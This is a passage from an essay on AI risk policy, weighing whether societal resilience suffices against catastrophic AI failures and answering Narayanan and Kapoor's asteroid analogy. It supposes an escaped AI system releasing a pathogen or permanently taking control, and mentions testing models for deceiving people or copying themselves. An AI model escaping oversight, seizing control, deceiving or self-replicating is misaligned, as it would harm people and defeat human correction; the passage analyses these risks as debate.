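The most serious objection is that resilience depends on surviving the first failure. A society that recovers from an accident can find the cause and repair the weakness before the next one. If one escaped system released a pathogen that killed most people, or took control permanently, remedies would be worthless. Only avoidance and defence could help, and they would have to work the first time. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of the problem, warning that some harms may become irreversible if society reacts too slowly.

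Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact. Astronomers, however, could measure the asteroid's path before it arrived. Researchers can test whether a model deceives people or copies itself, but they have no comparable way to measure whether the world would recover from a kind of accident that has never happened.
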